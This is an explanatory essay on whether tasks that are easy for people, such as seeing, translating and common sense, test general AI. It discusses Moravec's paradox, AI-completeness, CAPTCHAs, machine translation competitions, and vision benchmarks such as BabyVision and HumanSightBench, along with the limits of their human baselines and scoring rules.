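# Vision, language understanding and common sense as tests of progress toward general AI

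## What it means to test a machine for general intelligence

General AI (AGI) means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it. One long-standing proposal is to test machines on what people find easy. Almost any adult can tell what is in a photograph, follow a story, or predict what happens to a glass that slides off a table. For decades no program could do these things outside a narrow setting, although early programs could play checkers and solve calculus problems. The computer scientist Eyal Amir points out in the University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans* that a person who looks at a picture of a chair knows at once whether the scene makes sense, with the chair on the ground and somebody in it, or whether the chair is hanging in mid-air. Some researchers called such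 problems AI-complete, meaning that only a system with general intelligence could solve them.

### Problems that looked easy

Seymour Papert's *The Summer Vision Project* (1966) set out a plan for the artificial intelligence group at MIT to work on machine vision that summer. Its programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the regions, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The target for July was a scene of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a uniform background, with each face in a single colour or texture. The target for August was objects with busier surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then tools and cups.

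Papert's stated aim for the summer at MIT was "a significant part of a visual system", which is less than the attempt to solve vision described in popular retellings. The scenes planned for July were also simple, but the schedule was still far too optimistic, going from plain bricks to cups in about two months. Several years later, the *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) was still describing the group's work on computer vision at length. According to *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), programs matched people at segmentation, which means marking out each object in a picture, only in the 2010s. Segmentation is close to the first step in Papert's plan, though the photographs of the 2010s were much messier than his bricks.

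Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded from this kind of experience that what adults find hard can be easy for machines, and the reverse. Others now call this Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to bring computers to adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reprints the passage.

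Moravec (1991) concluded in *The Universal Robot* that, in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs of the time did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had two chess computers that ranked among the world's hundred best players when someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

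Moravec's explanation was that human beings and their ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Nobody notices the skill because everybody has it. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. In his view, people are not very good at it, but they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived. He grouped common sense with vision. A medical program of 1991 might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. By his rough estimate, average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about level with them at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense.

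It is less clear whether the paradox reflects what machines find hard or which tasks researchers choose to study. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would rate a broad sample of tasks for difficulty, once for people and once for machines. Researchers instead ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so a graph of them will show the pattern Moravec described. According to the essay, vision was also a standard illustration of the paradox until 2012 and 2013, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) sharply improved object recognition. The paradox therefore describes the record up to 1991 rather well but is a poor guide to which problems will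 stay hard.

### How a benchmark works

Most systems that researchers now test are language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A vision-language model also takes images. An encoder turns each image into vectors, or lists of numbers, which the model processes along with the words of the question.

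Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google built from elementary questions. It has 544 questions, some with a picture and some in text only. In one, the system must look at a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill but differ in wording or layout.

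The same answers can give a model very different scores, depending on how repeated attempts are counted, and a headline may report any of them. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times, and a separate language model compared every answer with the correct one. If a model gets five of its six attempts right, its chance of being right on a single try, which researchers write as pass@1, is 5/6, or 83%. Its chance of being right at least once in four tries is 100%, because only one of the six attempts was wrong. Its chance of being right in all four is only 1/3, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the wrong one.

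The top five models in the study by Kelly and colleagues answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But the same models answered all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries for only 80.5% to 92.4% of families.

A score of 96% means little without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. Here four people each answered the original question of every family, using pen and paper but no calculators or web search, and got 90.8% right. That figure depends heavily on how Kelly and colleagues selected the questions. They started with 315 original questions, on which people scored 80.3%, and removed every question that fewer than three of the four people got right, so the baseline after that cut could not have been below 75%. They then removed more families whose questions or answers proved faulty. The same people did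 not answer the three variants in each family. The leading models score above the baseline on a single try, but the baseline comes from four careful people answering questions chosen partly because people could answer them.

These numbers also offer a modern check on Moravec. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 kinds of question by how often people answered them correctly and again by how often models did. The two rankings ran in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be an exact reversal). People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models. This is evidence for the pattern, but the selection problem fully applies to it. A candidate question could enter the set only if at least one model got it wrong, and the human figures cover all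 315 candidates while the model figures cover only the 136 that were kept.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. It measures saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. A smaller result means the benchmark is more saturated. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones.

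Models can all pass the human baseline on a benchmark and still differ clearly from one another, so reaching human level is not the same as saturation. Saturation also differs from a plateau at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation and which a new kind of model may end. Changing the scoring rule can make a saturated benchmark useful again. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the leading models' single-try scores are within about two points of each other, but their sixteen-in-a-row scores are still spread out.

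To interpret a test score, we also have to separate the model's ability from the effect of its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it may remember from one step to the next and which tools it has. A model that miscounts the letters in a long word may get the number right if its harness lets it write and run a short program. Kelly and colleagues kept the harness to a minimum, with one question at a time and no tools, so that the results would reflect the model. Even then, the model's settings affected the results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 63.1% of families entirely right at its low setting for reasoning effort, which governs how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and 80.5% at the high setting.

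### From a task to an ability to general intelligence

Counting the mugs without steam in a picture is a task. The ability behind it is something like counting visible objects of any kind in any picture. General intelligence is much broader, and counting is at most a small part of it. A benchmark measures only performance on the task, so any claim about abilities or intelligence is an inference from the score.

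Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to tests of things that nobody can check directly, such as personality. A counting test that used only photographs of three or four objects would have low construct validity, because a system could score well by always guessing "three" or "four". According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

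The step from an ability to general intelligence is harder, because general intelligence is so vaguely defined. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) notes that researchers often treat a benchmark score as a stand-in for general intelligence, even though neither psychology nor neuroscience has settled what intelligence is. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, distinguishes two current meanings of general AI. A system may count as general because it performs well across many different tasks, or because it can learn new skills and recombine them.

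The definition of general intelligence affects what a failed test shows. If it means having a broad range of abilities, a system that cannot count objects in a photograph falls short. If it means being able to learn new abilities, the failure matters only if the system also cannot learn to count. Under either definition, success is weaker evidence than failure, because developers can train a system to count without giving it any other ability. In an early example, the chess computers of Moravec's day mastered a game that people had considered a mark of intelligence, but they could do nothing else.

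### The question in December 2026

AI systems now do work at the highest level of human intellectual achievement. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and that human experts had since unpacked the proof. On 20 November, the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

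The same month, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported results for eight models on questions about pictures. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, failed nearly three quarters of the counting questions even with three tries at each, although three people had independently answered every one correctly.

To test a machine for general intelligence, we need to know which easy-looking problems are real tests of it, and whether progress on them is slower than headline scores suggest. The second question is disputed. Su and colleagues hold that overall scores hide gaps in particular abilities, and their counting result is a striking example. But they had removed the questions that models already answered reliably, so we can infer little from the result about how often a model miscounts in ordinary use. On other tests, models have improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar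 games whose rules the player has to work out. In the results that ARC Prize publishes, the scores of OpenAI's newest models rose from 7.78% on 9 July 2026 to 99.95% on 2 September, so the July figure was not a lasting limit.

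## Problems thought to require all of human intelligence

A problem that really was AI-complete would make an ideal test of general intelligence, because solving it would be enough to demonstrate that intelligence. The entry for *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives as examples building a system that can see as well as a human and building one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. The 1991 version attributed the failure of all attempts so far to the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to require. The 2003 version has the same wording except for an updated date.

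Most accounts, including an entry on the online forum LessWrong, credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with the term "AI-complete" and usually date it to the 1980s. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and added that a solution to any one problem in AI would solve all the others, a much stronger claim than that vision and language are hard.

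### Bar-Hillel's argument about translation

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Bar-Hillel (1960), who asked in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* how a computer would translate "The box was in the pen". The sentence comes from a short story about a boy who finds the toy box he has been looking for. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and French, for example, uses a different word for each. Any reader picks the playpen at once, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The dictionaries and grammars of the time did not tell a computer how big things are.

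In a 1949 memorandum that helped start research on machine translation, Warren Weaver suggested that looking at enough of the words around an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. The idea was popular in the field, but the logician Bar-Hillel argued that it was true only for intelligent readers. The story about Little John never mentions sizes, so a computer could process all of it and still lack the fact it needs.

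Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the computer such facts. He thought this hopeless, because the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same.

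Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a person would have to check the output, so he wanted researchers to build aids for human translators. He also warned of an "80% fallacy", arguing that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the rest and that a few percent would stay out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and predicted that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach that of qualified human translators".

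### The analogy with NP-completeness

The word "complete" comes from the theory of computation. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as whether a finished school timetable has any clashes. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP has a fast conversion into it, called a reduction. A fast method for one NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, by first converting each into that one. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete.

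To define formally which problems require all of human intelligence, researchers need a mathematical stand-in for human ability. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, added a person to the Turing machine, the standard model of a computer. The machine can pass questions to the person, and a problem's difficulty has two parts, the work left to the person and the work left to the machine. In the simplest version, the person answers instantly and correctly. In other versions, the person may take time, make mistakes with some probability, or do better for a reward. The model offers a way to rank problems by how much human help they need, but it does not by itself show that solving one of them would solve the rest.

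In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy imagines a "human oracle", a function that can do whatever any human mind can do. An AI problem is one that the oracle can solve, and it is AI-complete if a polynomial-time program can convert every other AI problem into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. His proof is that any problem people can solve can be written as a question and put to the machine during the test.

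Yampolskiy then argues that a system that answers questions as well as people do, and can use earlier parts of the conversation, could pass the Turing test. A system that understands speech could too, because text-to-speech software can read it the questions. The argument doesn't work for chess, because a starting position on a chessboard holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question. He classes programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the AI-complete problems, because one could ask for a program that replies as a person would. When he wrote, no program could write software from a plain description outside narrow domains, but language models now do this routinely.

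Yampolskiy's proof that the Turing test is AI-complete is correct, but it relies on the judge being free to ask about anything, so the test already contains every other problem. Vision and translation are more limited in subject, so a proof for either would need a way to convert other problems into it. Yampolskiy does not have one, and he lists both only as strong candidates. His human oracle also pools the abilities of all human minds, so a machine that solved an AI-complete problem in his sense would outdo any single person.

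The analogy with NP-completeness also fails in a way that matters for testing. A method for an NP-complete problem has to work on every case, because a reduction may produce the hardest ones, but a benchmark contains only a sample of cases. A translation program could do very well on a benchmark and still fail on sentences like Bar-Hillel's, if they are rare enough.

### The argument in steps

Without a proof, the case for treating some problem X as a test of general intelligence rests on an informal argument:

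1. Solving X as well as a person does takes broad knowledge and reasoning.
2. A system with broad knowledge and reasoning can solve the other hard problems too.
3. So a system that solves X has general intelligence.

In a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted by Yampolskiy, Stuart Shapiro argues that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. Shapiro is more guarded about vision, arguing that interpreting an image may need general intelligence if "interpreting" is defined broadly enough. An ordinary vision benchmark may not meet that broad definition.

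The word "broad" can also change meaning during the argument. Choosing the right translation of "pen" takes knowledge of everyday sizes. Proving a theorem or counting mugs in a photograph takes other knowledge and skills, which a translation system might lack. And if general intelligence means being able to learn new skills, then even if the premises are true, we would also need to know that the system can still learn after its training ends.

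Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* raises a different objection. Suppose a system could translate difficult mathematics books into French perfectly, and had to understand the mathematics to do so. It might still be unable to prove a theorem or answer a question. If someone typed in "Is this theorem true?", the system would only translate the question, because nothing connects its understanding to those other tasks.

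There is a partial way around this. French has separate words for the two kinds of pen, so the system's choice of word in Bar-Hillel's sentence shows whether it has the sizes right. Someone could extract other facts by writing sentences whose translation depends on them, but it is hard to see how anyone could get a proof that way. The objection is a good one against a machine that only translates. Whether it applies to today's systems depends on how they work.

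### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, are a fairly clear example of a problem that turned out not to need broad knowledge. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined one as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass and current programs cannot. Yahoo was using one of their designs, which asked people to type a distorted word to open a free email account. Von Ahn and colleagues described the idea as win-win, because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody writes a program that breaks it and has solved a useful problem in AI.

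They made the bet precise by defining an AI problem as a set of cases, a probability for each case, and the correct answers, with the requirement that some fraction of people can solve it. A problem is hard if no current program reaches a given accuracy within a given time and the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find. A test qualifies as a CAPTCHA only if any program that passes often enough would also yield a solution to a hard AI problem. This reduces solving the AI problem to passing the test, and no such reduction is available for translation. But the AI problem involved is small. For Yahoo's test, it was identifying the word in a distorted image.

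Hardness in this sense is also temporary. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. Until then, a site could still tell people from programs by repeating the test. If people pass a single test 90% of the time and the best program passes 50% of the time, a site that requires at least four passes in five independent tests admits about 92% of people and the program about 19% of the time. The number of tests required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two pass rates, so a gap one tenth as wide takes about a hundred times as many tests. Few people would type hundreds of words to open an email account, and repetition no longer helps once programs do better than people.

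According to Yampolskiy, some attackers avoided the AI problem by hiring low-paid workers in developing countries to solve the puzzles, or by offering visitors to other sites pornographic images in return for solving them. The guarantee covers only programs, so these attacks beat the test without advancing AI. A test that reuses a small stock of images has a similar weakness, because an attacker can store the answers. For this reason, von Ahn and colleagues did not allow a CAPTCHA to depend on a secret database.

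Better software also solved the problem of distorted text, using neural networks trained to recognise characters. This brought the promised benefit, because reading damaged or distorted print is useful. But such a network needs no knowledge of toy boxes or playpens and can do nothing except read. The task was easy for people and had long been hard for programs, yet it required very little of human intelligence.

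Von Ahn and colleagues mentioned another possible test, in which the task is to judge whether a paragraph makes sense. In 2003, the best programs could not write a paragraph that did. Language models have since solved this problem, and they can also do many other things.

### Machine translation

Translation is a better candidate for a problem that requires all of human intelligence than reading distorted text is, since Bar-Hillel gave a reason why it needs knowledge of the world. His own example sentence is no longer much use as a test, because it has been in print since 1960 and was very likely in a language model's training data along with the answer. A model trained to predict enormous amounts of text also learns a good deal about which things fit inside which, without anyone entering the facts one by one. When it translates, it uses the surrounding words, as Weaver proposed, together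 with this learned knowledge, which is close to the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply.

The main competition in the field is the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which uses newly collected texts. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) has the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". (LLM stands for large language model, and MT for machine translation.) *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) called for an end to easy test sets. The organisers compared 60 systems on whole documents, and professional annotators marked the errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and won in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs where the organisers compared them.

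So Bar-Hillel's prediction of 1962 was wrong, at least for texts like these. But the organisers had obtained the human translations for the competition, and a gifted translator with plenty of time might do better. The best systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialised terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Literary texts came out as the easiest kind, but this may not hold for good novels, with their allusions and wordplay. The English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had not filtered the literary texts for difficulty as they had the news, speech and social media texts.

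Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though much of it relies on automatic judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, calls an older WMT test set mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 set significantly harder. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model graded the 2026 entries in 21 language pairs, and general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT 5.5 consistently ranked near the top. Such a judge may favour translations that closely follow the original's structure and mark down the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. In 2025, automatic scores ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human annotators then rated it well below the leaders.

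### Narrow translators or general models

The systems that now lead in translation are mostly general models. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, a set of slides on that year's results, reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task. Those engines used neural networks trained specifically for translation, and they produced useful translations for years without any sign of general intelligence.

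General models can also translate languages with little training material. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system for eleven languages that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash with no extra training. For each text, a keyword search finds similar sentences with their translations, and the model receives these as examples. The paper reports that, over 19 translation tasks, the system had the best score nine times on one measure of overlap with human translations and eleven times on another, by small margins.

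Cognitive Medium's objection is much weaker against systems like these, because people can give them any request in words. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write and revise several candidate translations, and then had language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best. In a separate part of the 2025 competition, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested language models in 30 languages on translation and four other kinds of problem, including reasoning about language and summarising a text in a different language. A dedicated translation engine could not attempt most of these problems.

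Machines reached the level of human translators only after their developers had built systems with broad knowledge, and those systems can do many other things. This is roughly what one would expect from Bar-Hillel's argument, though he thought machines would not reach that level. It gives defenders of AI-completeness a good reply to anyone who says that machines solved translation and general intelligence never arrived.

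It is less clear how much this supports the thesis, because the leading general models are also very large and expensive to train. Small open models such as GPT OSS 20B are general-purpose too, but they came near the bottom of the 2026 rankings. The leaders may therefore owe much of their advantage over dedicated translation engines to size. Developers also trained these models on text of every kind and for many tasks, so their other abilities did not come from translation, and their success at translation cannot show that solving it would bring those abilities too. The counting failures that Su and colleagues found in GPT-6 Astra suggest that some of those abilities are still missing.

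A specialised system that translated as well as the best general models and could do little else would be strong evidence against the thesis. Developers are still building translation models, such as the one in *Hy-MT3* (2026). But most teams in the 2025 competition used language models, usually by training an existing one further for translation, so even a specialised translator often starts as a general system. If such a translator matched the best general models, defenders of the thesis could still say that it had broad knowledge from the start.

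## Seeing what is plainly in a picture

Vision is the other standard example of an AI-complete problem, and it involves at least two kinds of skill. Recognition means naming what a picture shows, such as a mug or a fire engine. Perception, in the narrow sense used here, means picking up visible facts that the name leaves out, such as how many mugs there are, which of two shapes is larger, or where a line ends after it crosses three others. Machines became good at recognition about ten years ago, but researchers still disagree about how good they are at perception.

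### Naming the object

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to build the program that best identified which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program had five guesses and scored if any of them was right. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto got about 15% of the photographs wrong, against about 26% for the runner-up. By 2015, a network from Microsoft had an error rate below 4%. The human error rate usually cited was about 5%, but it came from one person, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had first practised on several hundred photographs. When the contest ended, many researchers regarded this kind of recognition as solved.

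Photographs on the internet mostly show objects in their usual places and the right way up. In 2019, a group led by Andrei Barbu at MIT tested how much this mattered. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions that varied the room, the camera angle and the way the object was turned, so some chairs lie on their backs and some hammers lie on beds. The benchmark, ObjectNet, has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. On the 113 kinds that are also in ImageNet, leading programs scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet.

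Broader training closed much of that gap. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet both named about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly on a single guess. On ObjectNet, CLIP got about 72% and the older network about 33%. So two systems with the same score on one benchmark can differ a great deal in the ability it is supposed to measure.

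### How a model takes in an image

Today's vision-language models use the same machinery for recognition and perception. Designs differ, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Software shrinks the picture if it is larger than the model accepts, then cuts it into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A picture 1,120 pixels square gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 patches of 14 pixels.
2. The encoder, a neural network of its own, turns the colours in each patch into a vector. It then adjusts every vector using the others, so that a patch containing only a curved white edge can come to represent the handle of a mug.
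3. A small connecting network converts the vectors to the length the language model works with. Many designs also merge each block of four neighbours into one, which would leave 1,600 vectors here. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, according to Qwen, the language model works with vectors of 5,120 numbers each.
4. The language model processes these vectors along with those for the words of the question and writes its answer piece by piece. The image vectors remain available while it writes.

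Detail can disappear at several of these points. Halving a picture's height and width removes three quarters of its pixels, and small print may then be illegible to anyone. Some encoders, including the one described in *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), avoid this by taking pictures at their original size. But large pictures can cause other problems. OpenAI told the computer vision company Roboflow that its GPT-5.6 Sol model becomes unstable on images of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, according to 钟 (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍*, an article on a Chinese technology site. OpenAI advised shrinking such images first or raising the model's reasoning effort.

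An encoder may also never have learned to record the detail. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with captions, and captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of clearly different pictures that CLIP turned into nearly the same vector, and wrote questions about the differences. On the resulting benchmark, MMVP, people got about 96% of the pairs right, while GPT-4V, OpenAI's main vision model at the time, got about 39%.

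Two other tests from 2024 showed similar failures in models that could already describe most photographs fluently. In BlindTest, models had to say whether two circles overlap, count how many times two lines cross, or follow a coloured path on a simple subway map. Four leading models averaged under 60%. BLINK poses classic computer vision problems as multiple-choice questions, such as which of two points is nearer the camera. People scored about 96% on it and GPT-4V about 51%.

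### BabyVision

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) test the visual skills that children develop before or alongside language. They identified 22 types of puzzle in textbooks for children under 12 and in standard tests of visual development, and picked about 100 example images. They then searched the internet for similar pictures and found about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable picture, and two experts had to agree on both the answer and the reasoning. The final set has 388 questions, each with its own picture.

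The puzzles fall into four groups. Fine-grained discrimination includes finding the one figure that differs from its neighbours or the shadow that fits a drawing. Visual tracking includes mazes and tangled lines. Spatial perception includes counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, or saying how a structure looks from the side. Visual pattern recognition involves continuing a sequence of shapes.

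Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs. GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. No model got much above 20% on counting stacked blocks, where the adults made no mistakes. The adults scored lower on finding identical figures (80%) and unfolding a cube (78%), but the best models were far behind them on both.

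Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group and one 45-minute lesson to finish. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four questions, and all the children came from one school population, so the exact ranking by age is not very reliable. The result also doesn't support the paper's claim that three-year-olds solve these tasks "effortlessly". They scored below Gemini, which was itself about 20 points below the six-year-olds, so they must have got quite a few questions wrong.

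The comparison with adults is much firmer. From the reasoning that models wrote out before answering, Chen and colleagues identified four ways of failing:

- **Loss of fine detail.** Asked which piece fits a gap in a honeycomb figure, Gemini described each piece in words ("shoulder", "neck") and chose one with the wrong outline.
- **Loss of manifold identity**, which means losing track of which line is which. Three pieces of rubbish were joined to three coloured bins by tangled lines, and Gemini switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.
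- **Failure of spatial imagination.** To say how a block structure looked from one side, Gemini worked out the height of each column in words and got the profile wrong.
- **Failure to find the visual pattern.** In a row of coloured octagons, Gemini followed where the brown segments moved and missed how the whole figure was changing.

### The verbalization bottleneck

Chen and colleagues trace all four failures to one cause, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. In their view, a model translates what it sees into language before it reasons, so it keeps "a red car on a road" but loses whatever language cannot express, such as the exact curve of an outline. This would explain why models did comparatively well on puzzles with a rule that can be put into words, such as a shape that turns by the same amount each time, where the best model scored 70%.

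They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 similar puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on visual tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that this kind of training mainly produces longer and better organised written reasoning, which is little help in following a line. Within visual tracking, though, the model got worse at mazes and connecting lines but better at metro maps, which also require following lines.

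Taken literally, the theory does not fit how these models work. The encoder's vectors are long lists of numbers, not words, and the language model can use them at every step of its answer. A strict bottleneck would also make one of the paper's results hard to explain. Gemini scored 83% on a set of line-following puzzles while answering in words like the other models, most of which scored zero or close to it.

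Models that draw their answers also struggle with these puzzles, which suggests that putting things into words is not the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues asked three image generators to mark the solutions to 280 of the puzzles on the pictures. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved a single maze. These scores are not directly comparable with the written ones, because drawing the whole route through a maze is more demanding than naming the exit.

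A weaker version of the idea seems right to me, but only in that written reasoning records geometry poorly. Once a model has written "the line curves left and goes down", any mistake in that sentence carries over into the next.

 Later results also count against the stronger version.

### From 50% to 90% in six months

Chen and colleagues suggested that progress might need new designs that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning. Scores rose before any such change was evident. Qwen reports that Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% on BabyVision and its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.7%, both without tools. The newer model is the same size and still a language model with a vision encoder attached.

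Models that can run programs score higher still. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and the announcement (Kimi, 2026) lists BabyVision scores for five models that could write and run Python code while answering. Claude Fable 5 got 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7%, GPT-5.5 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.2%. The best score is within four points of the adults' score, six months after the paper came out.

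The two sets of figures are an imperfect measure of progress. Gemini had no such tools in January, so part of the rise comes from the harness. BabyVision's questions have also been public since its release, and developers have an incentive to train on similar puzzles because buyers look at benchmarks. The small training experiment suggests that this helps by a few points, not forty. Even so, the rise from 28.9% to 65.7% without tools is too large to dismiss, and it makes the January scores a poor guide to what this kind of model can learn.

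### HumanSightBench

The counting failures of GPT-6 Astra come from a newer and larger test. HumanSightBench, which Su and colleagues built mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, has 2,876 questions with short answers, in 21 groups. A question had to pass five checks, or "gates":

1. The wording is clear. For a counting question, for example, it has to settle whether objects cut off by the edge of the picture count.
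2. There is only one correct answer.
3. The picture alone is enough to justify that answer.
4. People can solve it. Three adults who had not seen any model's answer each had 60 seconds, and could zoom in but not edit the picture. All three had to be right, although a question could survive one person's slip if a further reviewer found nothing wrong with it.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the text alone, since models sometimes answer without using the image.

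After these checks, and after removing questions that models already found easy, Su and colleagues asked each of the eight models every remaining question three times. They counted a question as solved if any of the three answers was right. The table shows the scores of three of the models, in per cent.

| Category | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (mostly counting) | 164 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 11.6 |
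| Semantic recognition (mostly colours) | 201 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 38.3 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 181 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 46.4 |
| Visual tracking | 118 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 29.7 |
| Space understanding | 172 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 33.1 |
| Reading text | 1,318 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 28.8 |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 82.5 | 73.1 | 57.9 |
| All | 2,876 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 37.2 |

Qwen-3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched in August, came second overall. The lowest of the eight scores was 24.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on counting alone, or 36 of 131 questions. It did much better on tracing lines, with 84%, although that group has only 25 questions.

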